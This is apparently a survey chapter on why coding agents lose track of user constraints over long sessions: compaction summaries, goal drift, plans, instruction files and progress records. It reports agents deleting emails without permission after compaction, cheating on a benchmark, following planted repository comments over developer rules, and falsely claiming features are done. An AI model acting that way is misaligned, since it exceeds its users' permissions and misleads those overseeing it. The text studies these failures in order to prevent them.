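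Adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total, reduced compliance in some models. At turn 5, Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point rule was 10% with the descriptions and 60% without them, while Mistral's was 50% and 73%. It isn't clear that length alone was responsible. Across the whole study, the amount of text predicted failures, but the number of turns did not. However, when Gamage gave two other models neutral tool descriptions of similar length, these produced 38% of the effect in one model and none of it in the other. All the conversations were at most about 35,000 tokens long, far below the point at which compaction would start.

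The migration ban resembles the bullet-point rule in one respect. A programmer who has just written a migration usually applies it next, so the agent has to hold back from a habitual step. Still, a formatting habit affects every long response, while the chance to run a migration comes up only a few times in a session. Gamage did not test whether rules about actions fade at the same rate. (Compliance with instruction files also falls within a session, as the next section describes.)

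The proposed remedy is to repeat the rules before compliance drops to 50%, which means about every 7 turns for Qwen and every 10 for Mistral. That threshold might be acceptable for a rule about bullet points, but it is much too low for a ban on running migrations, because a single violation can cause the harm. Repeating the ban whenever the agent is about to issue a database command would be better.

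### Specifications that arrive a little at a time

The developer may also reveal what she wants gradually over a long session. She might ask for currencies in the morning, mention after lunch that the API must keep its euro amounts, and bring up the CSV export an hour later. The agent has to combine all three messages to get the whole design.

Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When the Specification Emerges*, call the resulting loss SLUMP, short for "faithfulness loss under emergent specification". They took 20 recent machine-learning papers and had Claude Code and Codex build the system that each one described. In one condition, the agent received the whole paper at the start. In the other, it never saw the paper and received about 60 coding requests that gradually disclosed the same design. If F is a score for how faithfully the finished program follows the design, then

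SLUMP = F(whole design at the start) − F(gradual requests).

The score gives equal weight to two measures. For the first, a language model rated each of 371 components from 0 (absent) to 4 (faithful). The second is a reuse rate, the share of the functions and other public parts of stand-alone modules that later code used. An invoice agent would lower this rate if it wrote a currency converter and later wrote an export that did its own conversion instead of calling the converter.

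| Agent and condition | Component rating (0–4) | Reuse rate | Combined score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, gradual requests | 2.718 | 0.149 | 0.414 |
| Claude Code, whole design | 3.031 | 0.303 | 0.530 |
| Codex, gradual requests | 3.242 | 0.148 | 0.479 |
| Codex, whole design | 3.245 | 0.289 | 0.550 |

Claude Code scored higher on 16 of the 20 papers when it had the whole design at the start, and Codex did on 14. Poor reuse accounts for about two thirds of the score gap for Claude Code and almost all of it for Codex. Without the whole design at the start, Codex built the individual components just as faithfully but did not connect them as well.

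These figures can't show that the agents forgot anything. Yan and colleagues compared only the finished programs and say they did not measure drift within a session. Even with a perfect memory, an agent that starts building before it knows the full design will make early choices that don't fit the later requests. The agents that received requests gradually also had vaguer information. An audit found that 358 of the 371 components were firmly part of the design and could be worked out from the conversation, but the requests stated only about two thirds of them explicitly.

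There is some evidence that poor tracking caused part of the loss. The researchers built ProjectGuard, which records design decisions and the repository structure outside the conversation and gives the agent a short brief before each request. ProjectGuard closed 90% of the gap when used with Claude Code. The number of fully faithful components rose from 118 to 181, and severe failures fell from 72 to 49.

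### What the model keeps when the context fills

Coding agents usually start compaction when the text fills about 90 to 95% of the context window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). The harness asks the model to summarise the session, then replaces the old text with the summary. In OpenCode, the open-source harness studied in the paper, the new context begins with the system prompt (the harness's general instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue.

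OpenCode's request for a summary lists what the model should include: what it has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing, what comes next, and important technical decisions with their reasons. It also asks for "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". So the harness does ask the model to preserve rules. In the invoice illustration, the summary might nevertheless read:

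> The goal is to show invoices in each customer's currency. The currency field in the data model, the migration file and the PDF template are done, and the CSV export is in progress. Existing API fields stay unchanged. The next steps are to apply the migration, run the tests and finish the export.

An agent could easily continue from this summary. It still includes the instruction about the API, because that instruction describes the product. But it omits "don't run the migration until I have looked at it" and gives the obvious next step instead.

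To see how often this happens, Salle and colleagues studied 44 real SWE-chat sessions in which compaction had occurred. They used a language model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied when compaction occurred. In a second check, based only on the summary and the list of constraints, they assessed whether an agent working from the summary would still have the information in each constraint.

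| Kind of constraint | Example from the invoice illustration | Dropped from the next summary |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Show each customer's currency on the PDF | 6.2% |
| How to work | Let me look at the migration before you run it | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | Don't touch the tax code | 36.8% |
| All constraints, including other kinds | – | 19% |

The summaries kept about 81% of the constraints, but they dropped rules about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. The measured overall loss was higher with a judge from another model family, at 24.5% rather than about 19%. The sample is small and a language model assigned the categories, so the exact rates could be some way off, but a sixfold difference is probably too large to be the result of labelling errors.

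Salle and colleagues explain that the agent can see what has been built by reading the files, whereas a rule about how it should act may exist only in the conversation. After compaction, the invoice agent can open the PDF template and see that it formats yen. But nothing in the repository records that the developer wants to look at the migration before it is applied, and an unapplied migration looks like unfinished work.

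This explains well why losing a rule of conduct does more harm. It doesn't fully explain why the summaries drop such rules more often, since a model could just as well leave out what it can find in the files. Salle and colleagues suggest that the model writes down what it needs to continue the task, which it can do without the rules, though not correctly. Their experiments don't test this hypothesis.

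### Repeated compaction

A long session may go through compaction many times, and each new summary draws on the one before. If a rule about how to work has a 64% chance of surviving each summary, and the chances are independent, it has about a 26% chance of surviving three (0.64³). The real figure may be higher, because a rule that survives the first summary is probably one that the model treats as important.

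Salle and colleagues measured how instructions are lost over repeated summaries on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. The task has three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

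The mix of models may explain some of this rise. GPT-5.3-Codex, whose summaries left out 2.73 rules on average, also went through compaction most often at the lowest threshold, so it probably wrote many of the later summaries. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries left out only 0.51 rules on average and never all three. Salle and colleagues can't tell whether newer models write better summaries, but the difference is large enough that a user's choice of model could matter a good deal.

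An agent that loses a rule during compaction doesn't necessarily break it. In the ProgramBench runs that involved cheating, the cheating began before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't have started it. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already cheating may have little reason to repeat the rule in its summary. They did not measure what happened after compaction in the 44 real sessions.

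Benchmark scores are unlikely to reveal the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether compaction started at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. With early compaction, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.38 instead of 0.60 on a benchmark about reproducing research papers, but it did no worse on ProgramBench. In these tasks the goal never changes and the agent's progress stays in its files, which is why Salle and colleagues call the benchmarks "compaction-friendly".

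### Keeping the rules outside the summary

An experiment with an email agent in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing that lost rules lead to forbidden actions. It was based on a reported incident in which an AI agent deleted a user's emails although she had told it to confirm first. In the experiment, an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b had to suggest which emails to delete and was told "don't act until I tell you to". After 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced the conversation with a summary, and the user sent a message such as "continue".

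In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). The sessions combine 20 random seeds with five versions of the follow-up message, so they aren't 100 independent trials, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss.

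When the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Loss of the instruction can't explain those 13, because the agent had just received it again. In one session the researchers describe, the task was to suggest deletions, but the summary described it as deleting promotional emails and spam. A summary like that could lead the agent to delete emails despite the reminder.

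Wang and colleagues then tested how well different compaction methods preserve standing constraints, which they call side constraints. They inserted one constraint into each of a set of long conversations, most of which were made by joining shorter ones. On average, the methods preserved only 17% of the constraints. They also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in GitHub issues, using the coding runs that resolved those issues, and no method preserved more than 28.6%.

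This is far below the 81% in the SWE-chat sessions, partly because the 81% includes descriptions of what to build. Rules about how to work were kept only about 64% of the time in those sessions. The models also matter, since most of the summaries in this study came from fairly small open models, while the SWE-chat summaries came from Claude Code. A constraint inserted at the top of 100,000 tokens of mostly unrelated conversation is also easier to overlook than one from a developer who cares about it. The SWE-chat figures are probably the better guide for a developer using a strong commercial agent, but in both studies, rules about how to work were among the instructions most likely to disappear.

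Users can make a constraint somewhat more likely to survive. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised the survival rate from 9.1% to 22.0% for gpt-oss-120b with one summary prompt and from 24.4% to 38.3% with another. Most methods also preserved a constraint better if it came late in the conversation. Repeating the constraint helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

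Storing the constraints separately worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each of the user's messages and copy any standing constraint into a list. The harness then added the list to the end of every summary. The small model reads only what the user wrote, so it doesn't have to find a constraint among thousands of lines of tool output.

| Type of conversation | Constraints in the summary | Constraints in the separate list | Correct choices with the summary alone | Correct choices with the list added |
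|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The last two columns come from a test in which a model chose between two responses, one of which obeyed the constraint. Choosing is easier than obeying a rule unprompted in the middle of a task. Still, the method takes at most about 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens and needs no changes to the main model. Asking for a summary that emphasised constraints also helped, but those summaries kept fewer than 40% of the constraints in the chat conversations.

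The separate list would have preserved the instruction about the migration, but its entries must also be removable. If the ban stayed on the list after the developer had reviewed and approved the migration, the agent would refuse a step that she now wants.

### Compaction without a summary

Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *CliffCompaction* that a mostly correct summary is risky because the model treats it as complete and doesn't go back to the files. Their method instead shortens the session by deleting text and leaves the rest unchanged.

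Each compaction keeps the system prompt, the user's first message and the most recent turns in full. From the older turns, it keeps tool results of up to 500 characters and the first 300 characters of each piece of reasoning. It shortens each tool call to a signature, such as the name of the tool and the file it read. If the agent needs the file again, it can repeat the call.

The other difference is what happens to older history. Let L be the part of the session since the last compaction, and let C be the shortened history from before that. An ordinary summary combines both:

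new C = summary(old C + L).

CliffCompaction discards the old history and uses only the recent part:

new C = excerpts(L).

The agent therefore never works from a summary of a summary, and whatever remains is accurate, but it loses direct access to anything older. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as choosing precision over recall.

The agents in their tests performed well despite that loss. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Kimi K2.6 with a limit of 16,000 tokens solved 61.4% of the tasks using CliffCompaction and 55.5% using summaries. With its full context, it solved 59.2%. The average cost per task was $0.19 with CliffCompaction, $0.26 with summaries and $0.40 with the full context.

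But benchmark tasks like these state their requirements at the start, and CliffCompaction always keeps the first message. In the invoice example, the developer banned the migration in the first message, so the ban would survive any number of compactions. If the developer had added the ban an hour later, it would eventually disappear. Nguyen and colleagues write that user directives last for two compaction windows, though their published pseudocode has no step that keeps any older user message except the first. Either way, the method would be much safer for interactive work if it kept all of the user's messages, which are usually short compared with tool output.

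### When something else outweighs the instruction

A model may fail to follow an instruction that is still in its context because something else there influences it more. In early experiments, Arike and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt gave each agent a goal, such as maximising profit, but the agent also received news and messages from stakeholders that favoured a conflicting goal, such as reducing emissions. Several models moved away from their original goal over time, which the researchers called goal drift. They concluded that the main cause was pattern-matching, in which the model continues the kind of behaviour already present in its context.

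Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models. They measured drift at each step as

0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T,

where A is the money in shares that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in shares that work against it, and T is the total budget. If the agent has invested the whole budget, this is simply the share of money in the wrong place. With 75 in the right shares and 25 in the wrong ones, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 50/100 = 0.25.

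Under direct pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. Only GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for comparison, drifted noticeably. The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps before giving its full history to a newer model, which took over the task. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with extended reasoning, generally recognised the right goal but often didn't fully recover. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully.

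In a harder version, the agent had to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, most models identified the new goal and invested new money to pursue it, but didn't sell the old shares. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps.

A coding agent could make a similar mistake when it takes over a half-finished patch. Suppose a cheaper model has converted `total` to yen in the data model and the serializer, despite the developer's instruction about the API. A stronger model might read the instruction and write the remaining files correctly, but leave the earlier mistake in place. Menon and colleagues didn't test this. Their second simulation, in which agents prioritised hospital patients, suggests that the effect of inherited behaviour depends heavily on the setting.

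A clearer instruction sometimes helped. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the system prompt explicitly required the agent to use the entire budget, including the shares it already held. Without that requirement, some of the apparent drift may have been a reasonable reading of an ambiguous instruction.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents under competing pressures. They put a rule in an AGENTS.md file, which OpenCode adds to the system prompt, and gave the agent 12 requests in random order. Some rules favoured security or privacy, and others worked against them. For example, one rule told the agent to write passwords directly into the source code for convenience in testing, and its counterpart prohibited this. In half of the experiments, the code included comments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's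 friendly tip to a notice that auditors had found a critical privacy problem.

Comparing runs with and without the comments separates the effect of competing pressure from the fading influence of an instruction. GPT-5 mini never broke a rule to export user records without removing personal details when there were no comments, but almost always broke it when there were comments in favor of privacy. When a rule put speed ahead of security checks and there were comments in favor of security, violations rose from none at the first request to 100% by the ninth. Some violations, especially of the rule about passwords, also became more common as runs without comments went on, which may be due to fading or error.

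GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely yielded to pressure in the opposite direction, to give up security or privacy for convenience or usefulness. Grok Code Fast 1 did so in one experiment, when it exported user records with personal details after comments that the data was more useful with those details, and it told the user what it was doing.

Breaking these rules may not always have been wrong. If auditors had really found a critical problem, many developers would want the agent to stop and tell them. But comments are easy to fake, and Saebo and colleagues point out that anyone who can edit the repository could use them to override an instruction. An agent that finds such a notice should report the conflict and wait, because silently following the comment puts a stranger's text above the developer's instruction.

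The results are good evidence that comments can outweigh a rule that is still in the model's context. We can't infer much from them about how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers wrote the comments to be persuasive and designed rules that forced a choice between two values. The codebases were small, each experiment had ten runs per model, and all three models were small, fast, and weaker than newer ones.

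Stronger models may resist such comments better, but a model that does well in one setting can still do poorly in another. GPT-5 mini was one of the most reliable models in the share-trading simulation but one of the least reliable in the coding experiments. The coding rules conflicted with security and privacy, which developers train models to protect, so the comments may have reinforced a tendency the model already had.

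Most repositories contain milder pressures that nobody designed. When a programmer starts Django's development server with an unapplied migration, Django warns that the project may not work properly and gives the command to apply it. This helps most programmers, but the invoice agent would see the warning every time it started the server, long after the developer typed her instruction. None of these studies measured how often an agent follows a routine message like that over the user's instruction.

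## Writing the goal down: plans, instruction files and progress records

The ban on running the migration would be safer in a file than in the conversation, because compaction can't delete a file and the agent can reread it at any time. But the file helps only if its content is still correct and the agent rereads it before the relevant step. Who may edit the file also matters, because an agent that rewrites a rule can weaken it without anyone noticing.

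| Record | What it preserves | Who should be able to change it | When the agent rereads it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take | The agent, unless the user has approved the plan | Often never, unless the harness repeats it | Controlled tests, mostly on bug fixes |
| Instruction file | Commands, conventions and lasting rules for a project | The developers | At the start of each session | Controlled tests and a study of real commits |
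| Progress record | What is finished, what is left and what went wrong | The agent, within limits | At the start of each new context window | Mostly company accounts |
| Specification | What the software should do, and why | The user or her team | When a task affects the behaviour it describes | Little direct measurement |

### How closely agents follow a given plan

Many harnesses include a plan in their general instructions. SWE-agent's has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and test the fix. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) measured how closely four models followed this plan and several altered versions of it over 21,120 runs. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, all well behind the best current models.

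A program assigned each action to a phase. It counted a new test as reproduction if the agent wrote it before editing the application, and as validation if the agent wrote it afterwards. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels matched the program's almost perfectly.

The compliance score combines three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

- Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at all.
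- Order is the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned sequence, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined.

The score is their geometric mean:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

In one run, the agent wrote reproduction tests at step 1, began reading the code at step 5, edited it at step 8 and validated the change at step 10. Three of the four phases were in the planned order, so the order score was 3/4.

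Suppose another agent skips reproduction but also runs the project's existing tests, which the standard plan doesn't mention. Coverage and order are both 3/4 and fidelity is 4/5, so compliance is (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.8)^(1/3), or about 0.77. The skipped phase lowers both coverage and order, and running the existing tests lowers the score even though it is usually a good idea. The score therefore measures how closely an agent follows the plan rather than how good its work is.

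Successful runs were significantly more compliant with the plan than failed ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. For DeepSeek-V3 the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60), and for GPT-5 mini the failed runs were slightly more compliant (p = 0.285). Liu and colleagues conclude that following the plan helps all four models, which is more than these results support. Failure can also cause low compliance, since a run that ends early never reaches the later phases.

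Changing the plan gives better evidence of what it does.

| Change to the plan | What the models did | Effect on tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No plan at all | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini kept most of the usual phases, while the DeepSeek models mostly just read and patched | Fell for all four, substantially for the DeepSeek models |
| Reproduction removed | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced some bugs | Fell for all four |
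| Validation removed | Some validation remained | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini and slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran them | Fell slightly for those two and more for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little changed, except for DeepSeek-R1 | Hardly changed, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 often complied, while Devstral-small often reproduced the bug first anyway | Rose from 191 to 196 for DeepSeek-V3 and fell moderately for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
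| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Compliance rose for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others | Rose for all four |

DeepSeek-R1's results provide little evidence about planning. The model wrote malformed tool calls in 349 of the 497 SWE-bench Verified tasks when the plan lacked the reproduction phase, and its tool calls failed in 413 when the plan included a summary. Many of those runs ended before the model could follow any plan.

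Liu and colleagues also conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan, although DeepSeek-V3's performance fell much less without the validation phase than without any plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only that phase. The models may have treated the omission as a sign that the step was unnecessary, whereas with no plan they relied on their training. If so, an invoice plan that lists five files but omits the CSV export could make the agent less likely to find that sixth file.

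For long sessions, the most useful finding is that the reminders helped all four models and added only some repeated text. The improvement also held on the tasks that each model had consistently solved or consistently failed in three runs with the standard plan. However, the total number of runs suggests that each altered plan was tried only once per task, so small differences such as 191 against 196 mean very little. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Pro, but only 31 of its tasks were suitable. Average compliance there was 13% lower.

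### Plans that agents write for themselves

The standard plan is so general that almost any bug fix roughly fits it. Agents are much worse at following specific plans they write themselves. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (September 2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues had three models choose a type of plan for each task, such as a fixed list of steps or a hierarchy of smaller goals, and then write the plan. The harness gave the plan to an ordinary agent loop as text, without enforcing it. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out, in the declared order, every step that the program could match to an action. Extra actions between steps were allowed.

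The researchers also built harnesses that enforce a plan. In the hierarchical harness, a coordinating agent divides the task into smaller goals and hands them to separate workers. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Runs that kept to the plan, when given as text | Solved with no plan | Solved with the plan as text | Solved with an enforced hierarchical plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
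| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.4% | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5% | 17.9% | 22.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | 12.7% | 12.6% | 29.0% |

According to the paper's summary, agents kept to the plan in 22 to 45% of runs across three benchmarks, but the detailed results for coding are lower, at 12 to 25%. Agents kept to longer plans less often, following 13 to 26% of plans with four or five steps and 4 to 16% of those with six or seven.

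Writing a plan and then working as usual helped only one of the three models. The enforced plans helped all three, but the hierarchical harness also changes how the agents divide the work and what each one sees, so the whole gain shouldn't be credited to keeping to the plan. On simulated household tasks, another model's ratings of plan quality had almost no relationship with success (the correlation was never above 0.18).

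The rates of departure are also rough. Two people checked 100 of the household runs and agreed only weakly about which ones kept to the plan (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The program's results matched theirs about as weakly, and Oota and colleagues report no such check for coding. The program may also count sensible revisions as failures, because it compares each run with the steps as first declared, even though one of the four types of plan is meant to change after each step.

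### When departing from a plan serves the user

GPT-5 mini seemed to use good judgement about when to follow the plan. It often skipped reproducing easier bugs, where the report probably contained enough information to find the fault, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. In other runs, following the plan did harm. Each of the four models that Liu and colleagues tested failed between 11 and 34 tasks with the plan that it solved without one. Much of that was chance, but between 4 and 16 tasks per model remained after the researchers excluded those with inconsistent results.

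When Liu and colleagues read these runs, they found that the plan had led the models to write incorrect reproduction tests and then keep changing their patches in response to them. Without the plan, the models skipped the test and fixed the bug. Liu and colleagues warn that the models may have remembered some of the fixes from training, so this isn't proof that skipping the test was the better method.

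An agent has good reason to change its plan when it learns something the plan didn't take into account. If the invoice plan lists five files and the agent discovers that the CSV export reads `amount_due`, it should add the export to the plan. The agent has much less reason to drop a step because it is slow, or because a test keeps failing for reasons the agent hasn't investigated.

Some entries in a plan aren't the agent's to change. "Wait for the developer to look at the migration" might be step four, between writing the migration and updating the serializer, but it is also a standing constraint. It should be recorded separately, because an agent that reorganises the plan could easily move or delete it if it appears only as a step. Once the developer has approved a plan, the agent can swap the order of the PDF template and the serializer without asking, but it should ask before replacing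 the stored exchange rate with a live one, because that changes what she will get.

The agent should also write down why it changed the plan. Otherwise an agent in a later session may notice the old step is missing, assume somebody forgot it, and put it back.

### Instruction files change behaviour more than success

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instruction files help agents solve tasks. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 new ones from 12 less familiar repositories whose developers had written such files. Four combinations of agent and model attempted the tasks without a file and with one that the agent had generated. They also attempted the new tasks with the developers' own files.

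Generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on the new tasks, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). Generated files increased the cost by 20% and 23% on the two sets of tasks, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

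The agents did act on the instruction files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. When given a file, they also searched more, read more files and ran more tests. But the repository overviews in many of these files did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini also spent steps looking for the instruction file and rereading it when the text was already in its context.

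The instruction files may have had little to add because the task descriptions were already detailed. Many of the original problem reports were too vague, so the researchers had a model write descriptions with precise specifications. An instruction file can add much more when a developer types only two sentences. In addition, the tests check what the code does, so a patch can ignore every naming convention in the file and still pass.

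*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared 288 runs by Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three repositories. Claude Code solved 53.3% without an instruction file and 55.6% with one, while Codex solved 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. The experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect, so these results can't rule out a useful benefit.

Khatri inspected runs that narrowly failed. One task required an agent to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent built the requested optimisation but introduced a bug. A file of project conventions wouldn't have prevented either mistake, because the agents lacked skill rather than information about the repository.

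In one of the three repositories, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code then ran the full suite 2.44 times per run instead of 3.67, and its average time fell by about 23%. These results come from only five tasks and an analysis that Khatri had not planned, but they suggest that an instruction file could save time in one project and waste it in another, depending on whether it leads the agent to run fewer tests or more. That might help explain why Lulla and colleagues found in an experiment that AGENTS.md files went with a 28.6% shorter running time (cited in Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026, *Do They Do as They Are Told?*), while Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs.

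### Some rules are followed and others never are

Voria and colleagues studied real projects instead of benchmark tasks, matching 621 versions of instruction files to 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. A language model extracted 14,902 possible instructions from the files and kept the 6,552 that were explicit, described a concrete action and seemed possible to check from the committed files. Another model then wrote a small program to check each instruction, and the researchers kept 4,123 programs that passed their tests.

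Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and never followed others. Compliance varied by kind of instruction and by agent.

Part of that split may come from the small number of commits for each instruction. The median instruction had only three relevant commits, and about a quarter had just one, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%. Even with three commits, an agent that follows a rule 70% of the time, independently in each commit, will score 0% or 100% in 37% of cases (0.7³ + 0.3³). To limit this problem, the researchers repeated their comparisons using only instructions with at least three or five commits.

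The checking programs have their own bias. Many look for violations and report compliance if they find none. The programs also receive the whole file from before and after the commit but no list of changed lines, so they may attribute an old violation to an agent that only left it in place.

More importantly for the invoice developer, the study excludes rules that leave no trace in the code. The committed files don't show whether the agent obeyed clear instructions such as "run the linter" or "don't run the migration until I have looked at it". Compaction most often drops rules about how to work, which are also the hardest to check afterwards.

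### Rearranging the file makes little difference

Developers often worry that an instruction file is too long, or that an important rule is in the wrong place. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether either affects how well agents follow instructions, using 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One instruction in the file told the agent to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. A program checked 16,050 functions for the comment. Agents never added it when there was no instruction file.

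The table shows the main comparisons, all from one codebase and one model.

| What varied | Functions with the required comment |
|---|---|
| Length of the file: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule, from the top to the bottom of a 250-line file | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of instruction files: one, two or four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting instruction in a second file: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

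None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A further analysis supported no effect for length and contradiction, with the data about 10 and 19 times more likely, respectively, under no effect than under the alternative. There is no such support for position or number of files. The experiment makes an effect larger than about six percentage points unlikely, but a smaller one could exist.

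The contradicting instruction was also rather mild. It called for clean function bodies without comments, while the main rule specified an exact comment and included a reason for it. A second rule banning `// @tracked` by name might have had more effect.

Compliance fell as the agent wrote more code, with the odds of including the comment dropping by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. If the first function has a 70% chance of including it, its odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Ten functions later, the odds are 2.33 × 0.944^10, or about 1.31, which is a 57% chance.

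The real decline was much less regular. One of the three larger tasks showed no overall downward trend, while on another, building an analytics page, the odds of compliance fell by about 17% per function. In that task's component files (reusable parts of the interface), compliance fell from 98% in the first three functions to 66% in the next twelve and 14% after that, but it stayed high in page and layout files. The kind of code therefore matters as well as how much the agent has already written. McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the results and had not planned to test it, so it needs independent replication.

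Nearly every session on the three larger tasks missed the comment at least once. Across all tasks in the main conditions, 756 of 1,150 sessions did, and the two smallest tasks account for at most 82 of these. That leaves at least 674 of the 690 sessions on the larger tasks, or about 98%. When a rule has to hold in every function, putting it in the instruction file is not enough, and the project needs an automatic check such as a linter rule.

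### Why these findings are compatible

Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that agents generally follow instruction files, while another study found that agents missed one rule in about a third of functions. Both can be true because the studies count different things. Using `uv` once is enough to follow a file's recommendation, but an agent that writes 16 functions has 16 chances to forget a required comment. It could add the comment to ten of them and still look strongly influenced by the file.

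An agent can also follow a rule without solving the task. If the hidden tests don't check for `// @tracked`, an agent that adds it everywhere doesn't score any higher for doing so. McMillan found no clear relationship between adding the comment and passing tests after accounting for the task.

The sharp split between rules in real projects is also consistent with this. McMillan kept the rule the same and rearranged the text around it, while Voria and colleagues compared thousands of different rules. A rule's content may matter a great deal even if its position in the file doesn't. A rule that matches what the model would do anyway will look perfectly effective, while one that goes against a strong tendency of the model may fail wherever the developer puts it.

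The decline within a session is also consistent with the results for length and position. The harness loads the file before the agent writes anything, so two sessions with very different files can start at a similar level and decline in a similar way.

For the invoice project, it makes sense to leave out the tour of the repository and include facts the agent can't easily discover, such as "the finance team imports the CSV export into its accounting software". The order of the paragraphs probably isn't worth much time. All of this evidence has limits, though. McMillan tested one trivial comment in files of up to 500 lines, and whether an agent obeys a ban on a dangerous action may depend on different things.

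### Records for work across several context windows

When a task takes many hours, a new session may have to continue without the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a design for this problem. Without it, agents tended to attempt too much at once and leave the work half finished, or to see existing work and declare the project complete too early.

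In the new design, a special prompt for the first session makes the agent an initialiser, which sets up the project but doesn't build the product. It writes a list of features, a progress file and a script that starts the application, and makes a first commit. In each later session, the agent reads the progress file and the recent commits, checks that the application still works, and picks one unfinished feature to work on. It then commits the code and updates the progress file, so that the next session starts from a working version.

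Every feature in the list has a flag that is false until the feature passes its check. An entry for the invoice task might look like this:

```json
{
  "feature": "A customer in Japan sees yen on the PDF invoice",
  "check": "Create a 100-euro invoice at 160 yen per euro. The PDF shows 16,000 yen.",
  "passes": false
}
```

The agent may change the flag but not the feature or the check, which stops it from finishing early by shortening the list. Anthropic's design puts this rule in the prompt, and a harness could enforce it by rejecting any other edit to the file. The flag is only the agent's claim that the feature is complete, and such claims are sometimes false, so something other than the agent should run the check.

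The commits also serve as checkpoints, from which the agent can recover a good fix that a later edit has ruined.

But a feature list mainly records what to build, which compaction already preserves fairly well. The ban on running the migration isn't a feature and can't naturally be marked as passing, so an agent that starts with a fresh context and reads only the list could easily run the migration.

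Anthropic's later *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes a system that divides the work among three agents. A planner expands the user's short request into a full specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator tests the running application and reports faults. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agree in writing on what counts as done, so the generator can't choose an easier standard after seeing its results.

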